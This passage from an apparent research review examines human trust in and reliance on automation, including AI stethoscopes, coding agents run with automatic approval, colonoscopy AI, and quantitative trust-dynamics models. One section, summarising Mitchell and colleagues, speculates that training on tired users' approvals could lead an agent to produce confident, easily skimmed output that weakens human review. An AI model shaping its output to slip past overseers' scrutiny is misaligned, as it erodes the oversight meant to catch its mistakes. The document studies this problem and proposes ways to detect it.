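The main result provides a rough check on the figure of 2.33. If the examined patients had only an average risk of heart failure, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would have raised the total across all registered patients by about 2.4% (1.33 × 12,725 ÷ 701,933), slightly more than the 2% increase at the top of the main result's confidence interval. But the British Heart Foundation says that doctors used the device on people with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs, whose risk must have been well above average. If their risk was three times the average, the total would have risen by about 7%. This calculation overstates the expected rise because it treats every examination as a different patient with a full year in which to receive a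 diagnosis. Even so, it suggests that part of the 2.33 reflects which patients the doctors picked. The device may still have helped, but probably by less than that figure implies.

Neither comparison shows whether doctors were right to leave the device unused, because the records don't distinguish patients with undiagnosed heart failure from healthy ones. The low use doesn't count as under-reliance either, since in most consultations there was no output to reject.

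A smaller study did identify which patients had the disease. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that 357 patients were examined with both an AI stethoscope and a traditional one. There were only 13 cases of audible valve disease, of which the AI stethoscope detected 12 (92%) and the traditional one 6 (46%). Trained study co-ordinators operated the AI stethoscope, however, so the results provide little evidence of how GPs would use it.

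### Users who let a coding agent run unchecked

Reliance on coding agents has moved in the opposite direction. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands on its own. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how these habits vary with experience. Blockchain News reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who have reached 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one instruction.

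People who approve more also interrupt more, and some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. A user who checks each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but a user who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt. Without a count of refusals, the figures cannot show whether experienced users stop more of the agent's actions in total. It is also impossible to tell whether the actions they stop are the mistaken ones without knowing which actions were mistakes.

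The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval, published in February 2026, cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent, or who never felt safe leaving it alone, are unlikely to be among them. Part of the rise from 20% to 40% may come from cautious users dropping out, as well as from users becoming less cautious.

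Anthropic writes that the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust" (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026). It adds that some users may simply be changing a default setting to suit their preferences as they become familiar with the agent.

Trust of this kind can be justified. Suppose that checking an action takes half a minute, and that one action in 200 contains a mistake the user would catch. The user then spends 100 minutes checking for each mistake caught. That is too long if the mistake would take ten minutes to repair, but worthwhile if it would delete a customer database. A user who has learned how reliable the agent is could reasonably stop checking routine edits but keep checking dangerous commands.

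Fatigue would also increase the use of automatic approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users get so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Such users lose little by turning the requests off.

Both can happen in the same person. A tired user turns off the prompts, sees nothing break, and concludes that the agent deserved the freedom. But a user who no longer checks sees only the errors that are obvious without checking, so the agent's record looks better than it is.

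To separate trust from fatigue, researchers would need to know how people review actions. If fatigue is the cause, users should spend less time on each approval as a session goes on, even when the actions become more complex, and should recover after a break. If trust is the cause, they should keep reading the risky actions carefully. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking review times to detect waning attention, but there are no review times to track once a user has turned on automatic approval.

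A second Anthropic report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives some support to the idea of earned trust. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical instruction from a user rated as an expert in the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Sessions with users of at least intermediate expertise reached "verified success" 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. If people gave the agent more freedom mainly out of carelessness, one would not expect experts to give it the most.

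Expertise in the task is not the same as experience with the agent, though. The measures also depend on what users noticed. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The evidence for verified success could be a passed test, committed code or the user's confirmation that the work was done. A user who overlooks a mistake and says that everything works can therefore raise the measured success rate. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot measure real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone used the code later.

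### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Relying on a system may also make people worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that had tested this directly in clinical medicine, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. It concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

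Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that helps doctors detect adenomas during colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for other factors.

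The study was not randomised, and a seasonal effect, a longer trend or a change in the patients could have produced the same fall. A change in the patients is the most problematic of these explanations because, once the AI was in routine use, some patients were examined with it and others without. If doctors tended to use it for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The detection rate cannot rule this out, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed in either period.

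The confidence interval is also probably too narrow. It matches a standard calculation that treats all 1,443 examinations as independent, but only 19 doctors performed them. If a few doctors with low detection rates did a larger share of the unassisted examinations in the second period, the average would fall even if nobody's performance had changed.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. After three months of using the AI, they may have searched less thoroughly without it. They could correct such a habit quickly once they knew about it, whereas a doctor who had become worse at recognising adenomas would need practice. Testing the same doctors again after several weeks without AI would help distinguish these explanations.

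### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their much broader claim about AI agents as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper applies Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* to these agents.

Agents need supervision while they work because they may delete files or make payments, and finding a mistake afterwards can be too late. Testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. The user has to supervise the agent while also doing their own job. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents produce plans, reasoning and records of their actions faster than people can meaningfully review them.

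In Anthropic's study of expertise, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. At 240 words a minute, a user would need ten minutes to read one turn's output, and longer to check it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who hand over demanding work become less able to supervise over time, because they get less practice at judging evidence and spotting anomalies. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and a tired user may approve a plan because it reads well. If training treats that approval as a sign of success, the agent may learn, without anyone intending it, to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

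The evidence is strongest that people take shortcuts now. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also quote developers who find approving an agent's actions stultifying. The evidence for lasting decline is less direct, and comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from work with chatbots, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that tested how well the same people catch an agent's errors before and after months of supervising it.

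The claim that oversight itself causes the harm is therefore an inference, and the slogan does not separate two possible causes. People may lose skill because the agent now does the work, or lose attention because approving its actions is tedious. Regular practice without AI would address the first cause, while breaks and fewer approval requests would address the second. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all of these, but their argument does not establish which matters more.

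The feedback loop is more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Users tend to prefer models that agree with them, which makes one link plausible. To look for the whole loop, they suggest checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and take this as another reason not to count on human feedback to correct the problem. But it would also weaken the loop, because tired users' approvals would have less influence on training.

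They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. The Claude Code data show that users change their habits with experience, but not whether the new habits are safer.

Among other remedies, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's, although this did not help physicians in the heart-sound experiment. Like Neely, they also suggest planting known errors in live work. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge performance.

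### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system's provider must enable overseers to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration and border control. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI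 has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since training did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from wrong advice.

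## How does trust change as an operator sees a system succeed and fail?

An operator's trust in a system usually rises a little after a success and falls, often by more, after a failure. Models of this process update the level of trust after each outcome, so a designer can estimate an operator's trust from the system's record without interrupting the operator to ask.

Lee and Moray published an influential early model of trust in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment behind it. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust out of ten after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust grew slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each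 fault.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write the resulting time-series model as:

*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁*P*(*t*) + *A*₁φ₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *A*₂*F*(*t*) + *A*₂φ₃*F*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

*T* is trust on trial *t*, *P* is the plant's performance (output divided by input), *F* records whether a fault occurred, and *a* is random noise. *A*₁ and *A*₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and the φ terms set how much carries over from the trial before. Suppose φ₁ is 0.8 and a fault lowers trust by 2 points. Ignoring the other carry-over terms, trust is still 1.6 points lower on the next trial and about 1.3 points lower on the one after, even without another fault. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, also reports that the effects of faults were spread over several trials.

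Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model does not explain why trust should be a simple weighted sum, and that it needs measures of performance and faults that other systems may not have. The model also gives a fault the same effect whether it is the operator's first or fiftieth.

### Three regularities

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, set out three regularities that a model should reproduce. Trust at any moment depends on trust at the moment before, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as a person keeps using the same system.

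Most of the evidence for these regularities came from non-experts doing simple tasks, but *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) found all three among 50 licensed pharmacists. The pharmacists checked whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time, and rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each of 200 cases. Ratings on neighbouring cases were strongly correlated, and the correlation weakened as the cases grew further apart. An error by the AI changed trust by 15.80 points on average, compared with 2.98 for a correct output. Each error moved trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before, and the effect of correct outputs also declined over time.

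*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) reports a similar pattern in automated driving. Participants' trust rose gradually while the automation was reliable, fell steeply once they saw that it was imperfect, and recovered over the next few intersections if it made no further errors.

Trust may change more after failures than after successes even if people give both equal weight, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. Someone whose trust is 84 out of 100 can lose 84 points but gain only 16. If they move the same fraction of the way towards 0 after a failure as towards 100 after a success, failures will change their trust about five times as much, which is also the ratio Kim and colleagues found. To tell whether failures carry extra weight, a model has to separate the weight of an outcome from the room trust has to move.

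### The Beta model

Guo and Yang's model does this by summarising an operator's experience in two numbers. The first, *a*, is the accumulated evidence for trusting the system, and the second, *b*, is the evidence against. Trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, and the model predicts its mean:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed amount *ws* to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount *wf* to *b*. The model therefore describes each person with four numbers: the starting values of *a* and *b*, and the weights *ws* and *wf*.

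Suppose an operator starts with *a* = 100 and *b* = 50, and has weights of *ws* = 20 for successes and *wf* = 50 for failures. Their trust is 100/150, or 0.67. A success raises it to 120/170, or 0.71, while a failure cuts it to 100/200, or 0.50. If both weights were 20, a failure would still change trust twice as much as a success (0.08 compared with 0.04), because trust starts above one half. The higher weight on failures accounts for the rest of the drop to 0.50.

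Trust settles in this model because *a* and *b* keep growing, so each new outcome changes the ratio less. After 100 tasks with a system that is right 90% of the time, *a* is 1,900, *b* is 550 and trust is 0.78. Another failure lowers trust by only about 0.02, to 0.76, whereas a failure on the first task would have lowered it by 0.17.

In the long run the starting values stop mattering, and trust depends only on the two weights and the system's reliability *r*:

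settled trust = (*r* × *ws*) / (*r* × *ws* + (1 − *r*) × *wf*)

| System's reliability | Settled trust with *ws* = 20 and *wf* = 50 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.98 |

However long this operator uses the system, their trust never matches its reliability unless the system is always right or always wrong. With equal weights, the two would match. The gap does not necessarily mean that the operator underestimates the system, because a trust rating of 78 out of 100 is not a prediction that the system will be right 78% of the time.

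Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking their images for threats. The drones flagged threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and each participant rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model learned typical parameter values from the other 38 people, then adjusted them to fit the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

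The model's average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Optimo, a probabilistic model by Xu and Dudek. The fitted weights were generally higher for failures than for successes, which is better evidence of a bias towards failures than the raw size of the changes in trust. The model did poorly for some participants, including people whose trust swung widely throughout.

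The comparison somewhat favours the Beta model. Optimo normally also uses the operator's behaviour, such as when they intervene, but Guo and Yang removed this information so that all three models had the same inputs. They also did not compare their model with a baseline that repeats the person's last rating, which should work well once trust has settled. When the Beta model received a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

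The model also treats all failures alike, whereas people lose more trust after some failures than others. Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen earlier. Participants chose a picture, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong, and a correct one raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also cite evidence that operators lose more trust when automation fails on easy tasks than when it fails on hard ones.

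### The delta rule

The delta rule, a standard model of learning in psychology, needs only one stored number, the operator's current estimate of the system's reliability:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the operator expected. The rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves in response to this error.

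With a rate of 0.2, one failure lowers an estimate of 0.80 to 0.64. The next three successes raise it to 0.71, 0.77 and 0.82. The operator therefore needs three successes to recover from one failure, even though the rule uses the same rate for successes and failures.

Trust models in engineering often have the structure of a delta rule. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe one by Gao and Lee in which new trust is (1 − *s*) times the old trust, plus *s* times the operator's current belief about the automation's capability, plus noise. Apart from the noise, this is a delta rule with learning rate *s* that uses the belief instead of the outcome.

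Under the delta rule, older outcomes count for less than recent ones. With a learning rate of 0.2, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.2 in the estimate, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. The last ten outcomes together make up 89% of the weight.

As a result, the estimate never settles. If a system is right 90% of the time, the estimate of an operator with a rate of 0.2 will average 0.90 in the long run but keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.10. A rate of 0.02 would reduce the fluctuation to about 0.03, but the operator would then barely react to a single failure. The pharmacists' shrinking adjustments are also hard to explain with a fixed rate. If their trust had drifted downwards, errors would have had less effect over time, but correct outputs would have had more. Both effects shrank, though this may be partly because some pharmacists grew tired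 of moving the slider.

In a two-speed version of the rule, which psychologists call the two-kernel delta rule, the operator keeps two estimates that start at the same value. The operator updates both from the same outcomes, one at a slow rate and the other at a fast rate. They normally use the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the system has changed.

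The table shows an operator whose trust starts at 0.80, with a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.30.

| Outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Estimate the operator uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Failure | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Success | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The operator stays confident after the first failure, loses confidence after the second, and regains it after one success. A rule that updates trust at a single rate cannot produce both these sudden changes and slow long-term learning.

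### Testing the rules against each other

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland and colleagues, 2024) compared these rules using data from three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. The 240 participants, all students at the University of Western Australia, classified vessels on a map as one of six types. For each vessel, they chose a type themselves, saw the automation's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the automation would be correct about the next vessel.

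The automation's reliability changed without warning in seven of the eight conditions. In the first experiment, participants classified 120 vessels, and reliability changed after the first 40. In the other two experiments, they classified 160 vessels in four phases of 40.

Strickland and colleagues fitted seven learning models to each person's estimates:

- the single-speed delta rule
- the two-speed delta rule
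- a Bayesian model that assumes the automation's reliability never changes and counts every outcome equally
- a model in which people recall one past outcome, usually a recent one, and base their estimate on it
- a model in which people use either the latest outcome or the average of all outcomes
- a model in which people look for earlier occasions that followed the same short run of successes and failures, and expect the same result again
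- an "if it ain't broke" model, in which people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then discard what they saw before the apparent change

They added a baseline model in which people learn nothing and their estimates vary randomly around a fixed value. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a model on how well it fits the data and penalises it for each adjustable parameter. The penalty matters because the two-speed rule has four learning parameters, while the single-speed rule has two.

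The two-speed rule had the best total score in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, where reliability started at 55%, it came second to the model in which people recall a single outcome. Without one participant, who had an unusual pattern of responses, the two-speed rule scored best there too. Strickland and colleagues found that the single-speed rule could match either people's strong reaction to the latest outcome or their slower learning about overall reliability, but not both.

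The totals do not show the large differences between participants. For 83% of participants, one model was clearly the best, though not the same model for everyone. The table shows how often the best model in this group was the two-speed rule or the no-learning baseline.

| Automation's reliability | Two-speed rule best | No learning best |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 75% | 42% | 21% |
| 60%, then 75% | 37% | 30% |
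| 95%, 55%, 95%, 55% | 37% | 7% |
| 55%, 95%, 55%, 95% | 22% | 17% |
| 75% throughout | 26% | 13% |
| 90%, 30%, 90%, 90% | 17% | 4% |
| 90%, 50%, 90%, 90% | 48% | 26% |
| 90%, 70%, 90%, 90% | 21% | 47% |

In every condition, even the overall winner was the best model for fewer than half of these people. The "if it ain't broke" model was best for between 4% and 37%, and the single-speed delta rule for between 5% and 22%. In the condition with the smallest drop in accuracy, the model comparison detected no learning in nearly half of these participants. Some of them may not have been trying, but a fall from 90% to 70% over 40 vessels means only eight extra errors, which are easy to miss or dismiss as bad luck.

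The experiments measured what people believed about the system's reliability, which Lee and See treat as contributing to trust but not as the same thing. Participants also had only one task and learned the right answer after every vessel. Operators who are busy, or who find out about errors weeks later, may learn more slowly or differently. The slider returned to 50% before each estimate, which encouraged people to give a fresh answer each time but may have pulled their answers towards 50%.

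### When the order of events matters

The Bayesian model that assumes constant reliability was the best model for at most 9% of the participants with a clear result in any condition. Its main weakness, which Guo and Yang's model shares, is that it adds up successes and failures without regard to their order. Starting from *a* = 100 and *b* = 50, one success and one failure give 120/220, or 0.55, in either order. Neither model can therefore show a recency effect, in which the latest outcomes count for more than earlier ones. Hutchinson and colleagues had found a strong recency effect in all of these data.

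If a system's reliability is constant, the order of its errors carries no information, so the best estimate of its reliability comes from its whole record. People seem to react to recent outcomes anyway, since the two-speed rule also did best in the condition where reliability stayed at 75%.

The order of successes and failures matters when the system's reliability changes. The table compares two ways of estimating reliability in the condition where it fell from 90% to 30% and then recovered. One is the average of all outcomes so far. The other is a delta rule that starts at 0.90 and has a rate of 0.04, the average slow rate that Strickland and colleagues found in that condition. The figures assume that the estimates move smoothly with the system's average performance.

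| Vessels classified | Reliability in the last 40 | Average of all outcomes | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 120 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 160 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Even after 80 vessels at 90%, the average is only 0.75, because vessels from the bad period still count as much as recent ones. The delta rule has almost recovered, though it was also well short after the first 40. Slow learning of this kind may help explain a finding in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), where participants who had experienced low reliability gave lower estimates later, when the automation was working well again.

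The Beta model ignores the order of successes and failures, which is more dangerous when a reliable system breaks. The operator in the Beta example has a trust of 0.78 after 100 tasks with a system that is right 90% of the time. In the model, it would take 27 failures in a row to lower that trust to 0.50, or 261 if the operator had completed 1,000 tasks. A delta rule with a rate of 0.2 would lower trust from 0.78 to 0.40 after three failures. If a designer used the Beta model to decide when to warn operators about a failing system, its estimate of trust might stay high long after they had stopped trusting the system.

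Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes constant reliability. In their test, the regular trust ratings would also have let the model correct itself, but operators at work may not provide them. One remedy would be to multiply *a* and *b* by a number slightly below 1 before each update, so that older evidence counts for less. The model could then follow changes in reliability, but trust would never settle completely.

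### Systems that improve or get worse during use

Many systems change while people are using them, because software updates can improve them and unfamiliar conditions can make them worse. Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada have tested how trust responds when reliability gradually rises or falls.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, when the two colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then change their minds. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest.

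Participants' trust did not change detectably in either group, but their behaviour shifted slightly. When the aid disagreed with them, they became more likely to adopt its answer as it improved, by about 2 percentage points per block, and less likely as it got worse, by about 3. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between the two was.

One possible explanation is that participants were judging individual cases. When the aid was less reliable, more of its disagreements would have been on images the participant had judged correctly. If people felt surer of those answers, they would have switched less often without changing their opinion of the aid. A model that updates trust after each outcome and then derives behaviour from trust would not capture this.

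Participants in this experiment did not learn whether their answers were right, so they had little direct evidence that the aid was changing. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) repeated the design with 80 people who saw the correct answer after every trial. Even with this feedback, trust did not follow reliability. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after its reliability had fallen to 50%, and people who started with the unreliable aid did not come to trust it more as it improved.

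Neither the Beta model nor the delta rule predicts this. Both groups experienced the same six levels of reliability, so by the end each would have seen about 225 correct recommendations and 75 wrong ones. Under the Beta model, people who began with equal trust should therefore have ended with equal trust. Under the delta rule, the group whose aid had just reached 100% reliability should have ended with more trust. First impressions seem to have outweighed both the full record and the most recent evidence.

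This result needs confirmation. The test of the difference between the groups has 452 degrees of freedom, although only 80 people took part. This suggests that the analysis treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. A flat average could also occur if some people's trust rose while others' fell.

The contrast with the vessel experiments may partly reflect the size of the changes in reliability, which were up to 60 percentage points at once in those experiments but 10 points per block for the colour-judging aid. The questions also differed. Hutchinson and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that the next recommendation would be correct, while Holland and Neyedli asked participants whether they agreed that they could trust the system. Someone who notices that a system has been right more often lately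 can raise the first answer without changing the second.

If a system improves with use, its reliability at launch may matter a great deal. In an earlier version of the colour experiment, without feedback, trust declined even as the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%. When the researchers started the aid at 70% instead, trust grew over the first four blocks and then levelled off. An aid that is right half the time in a choice between two colours is no better than a coin flip, so the first group had good reason to dismiss it at the start, but they did not regain trust when it became perfect.

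## How does an operator decide whether to accept automated advice?

An operator's response to a system's output depends on how reliable they believe the system is, how well they think they could manage alone, and often their own view of the case in front of them. Researchers have built several kinds of model to explain how people turn these beliefs into choices. Four of them cover when an operator hands over control, how advice affects a judgement that takes a few seconds, how acceptance changes from case to case, and how people combine a machine's estimate with their own.

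### Handing over control

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models an operator who can run a process by hand or leave it on automatic. It builds on decision field theory, a psychological account of how people deliberate. In that theory, a person's attention moves between the possible outcomes of each option, and their preference shifts towards whichever option looks better at that moment. They choose once their preference crosses a threshold.

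The original theory describes a single decision. Operators make many, and each one affects what they see next, so Gao and Lee extended the theory to cover a sequence. In their version, the operator's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their self-confidence. If the operator has accurate beliefs about both the automation and their own skill, and if one ignores random fluctuations, the preference *P* after *n* steps is:

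*P*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *P*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *d*

Here *d* is the automation's capability minus the operator's, and *s* is a learning rate, as in the delta rule. An operator working manually switches to the automation only when *P* rises above a threshold, and switches back only when *P* falls below the negative of that threshold.

Suppose the automation is better than the operator by 0.2, but the operator starts with a preference of −0.2, which favours manual control. With *s* = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.1, the preference changes as follows.

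| Step | Preference for automation | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.200 | Works by hand |
| 1 | −0.160 | Works by hand |
| 6 | −0.013 | Works by hand |
| 7 | 0.009 | Works by hand |
| 13 | 0.098 | Works by hand |
| 14 | 0.108 | Switches to automation |

The operator takes 14 steps to hand over control, although the automation was better from the start. For the last seven steps before the switch, they already prefer the automation, but not strongly enough to act on it. If the automation's advantage were only 0.1, the preference would approach the threshold without ever passing it, and the operator would keep working by hand indefinitely.

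Because of the threshold, an operator's choice depends on what they were doing before. If two operators both have a preference of 0.05, the one who has been working by hand will keep doing so, and the one who has been using the automation will leave it on. A model that calculates reliance from current trust and self-confidence alone would predict the same behaviour from both.

Gao and Lee tested their model on data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time during each four-minute trial, and faults affected first one mode and then the other. Some participants heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time between the two modes.

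Participants typically spent a whole trial in one mode, and the model's threshold lets it reproduce this. When Gao and Lee set the threshold to zero, the simulated operators switched back and forth within trials, and the fit fell to 6%. This drop exaggerates how much the model depends on a threshold, because they left the other settings at values chosen to work with one. They chose those values partly by searching for a good match to the same data, so the fit of 74% to 79% does not show how well the model would predict a new group of operators.

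### Why an operator may never go back

Gao and Lee argue that whether operators return to automation after it has failed and recovered depends on whether they can judge its performance without relying on it. An air traffic controller can see how well a radar is working even while disregarding what it shows, but someone can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it.

In Gao and Lee's model, an operator who can see the automation's performance moves their belief about it part of the way towards the truth at each step, and moves it further when the display is clearer. Gao and Lee got a good fit by assuming that participants who heard meaningful sounds closed half of the gap between belief and truth at each step, and that those who heard noise closed a tenth. An operator who cannot see the automation's performance gets no new evidence, and their belief drifts slowly back to what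 it was before they first used the system.

Suppose an operator's skill and self-confidence are both 0.7, and a series of faults has reduced their trust in the automation to 0.5, so they are working by hand. Engineers then repair the automation, which raises its capability to 0.9. The operator will hand control back to the automation when their trust exceeds 0.8.

If the operator can watch the repaired automation while working by hand, and closes half of the gap at each step (*s* = 0.5, the value Gao and Lee used), they switch back after about four steps. If they cannot watch it, the outcome depends on their first impression. If they originally put its capability at 0.9, their belief drifts back towards that figure and they switch back after about 70 steps, assuming the belief recovers by 2% of the gap at each step. If they originally put it at 0.75, their belief never rises above that, so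 they never switch back. In practice, random fluctuations in trust might eventually carry them over the threshold, or a supervisor might tell them about the repair.

Gao and Lee suggest that this could explain conflicting results in earlier experiments. In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiment, trust did not fully recover after the automation controlling a pump improved, whereas participants in two other studies promptly returned to using automation after it had recovered from failures. The explanation is plausible, but Gao and Lee proposed it after the results were known, and the experiments also differed in other ways. A direct test would give two groups the same automation with the same faults, but show only one group what the automation would have done while it was switched off.

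The same problem can arise with manual control. An operator who always leaves the automation on gets no evidence about their own ability, so one who starts with too little self-confidence may never discover that they could do better by hand. Bainbridge worried that disuse erodes skill, but in Gao and Lee's model an operator can fail to use a skill that is still intact.

The model represents the automation's capability as a single number and the operator's decision as a choice between automatic and manual control. Gao and Lee acknowledge that many systems don't work like this. A radiologist or an air traffic controller who receives advice on every case keeps control and decides each time how much weight to give the advice.

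### Advice during a quick decision

Evidence accumulation models describe what happens in the seconds before a person answers. Each possible answer has its own running total of evidence, and the person gives the answer whose total reaches a set level first. The models therefore predict both what people choose and how long they take.

Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used such a model to distinguish two ways people respond to advice. They can treat the aid as an adviser that influences how they process the evidence on the screen, or they can accumulate evidence directly from the advice, which then pushes them towards a response.

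Suppose two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, and an operator must judge whether they will. Each answer needs 100 units of evidence. The display adds 50 units a second to "conflict" and 40 to "no conflict". The aid wrongly recommends "no conflict". If it acts as an adviser, it might slow the total for "conflict" from 50 to, say, 42 units a second. If it drives the response directly, it might add 15 units a second to "no conflict".

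| | Time to reach "conflict" | Time to reach "no conflict" | Operator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 2.0 seconds | 2.5 seconds | Conflict (correct) |
| Wrong aid as adviser | 2.4 seconds | 2.5 seconds | Conflict (correct but slower) |
| Wrong aid drives the response | 2.0 seconds | 1.8 seconds | No conflict (wrong) |

A stronger adviser could also have led the operator to the wrong answer. The more important difference is that this kind of adviser cannot produce an answer alone. If the operator took in nothing from the display, neither total would grow, whereas with direct influence the advice alone would bring "no conflict" to 100 units after about seven seconds.

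Loft tested people on this kind of air traffic task with decision aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time, and without an aid. Participants were more accurate with correct advice than without any, and made more errors with incorrect advice. When they answered correctly despite incorrect advice, they took longer than on matched decisions without an aid. The less reliable aids had smaller effects on both choices and response times.

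According to the fitted model, participants mainly treated the 75% reliable aids as advisers, but accumulated evidence directly from the advice of the 95% reliable aids. Giving a more reliable aid more influence is sensible because, if both kinds of error are equally common, advice from a 95% aid multiplies the odds of the recommended answer by 19, compared with 3 for a 75% aid. But when advice triggers a response directly, the operator may answer before taking in much information from the display, including in the one case in twenty where the 95% aid is wrong.

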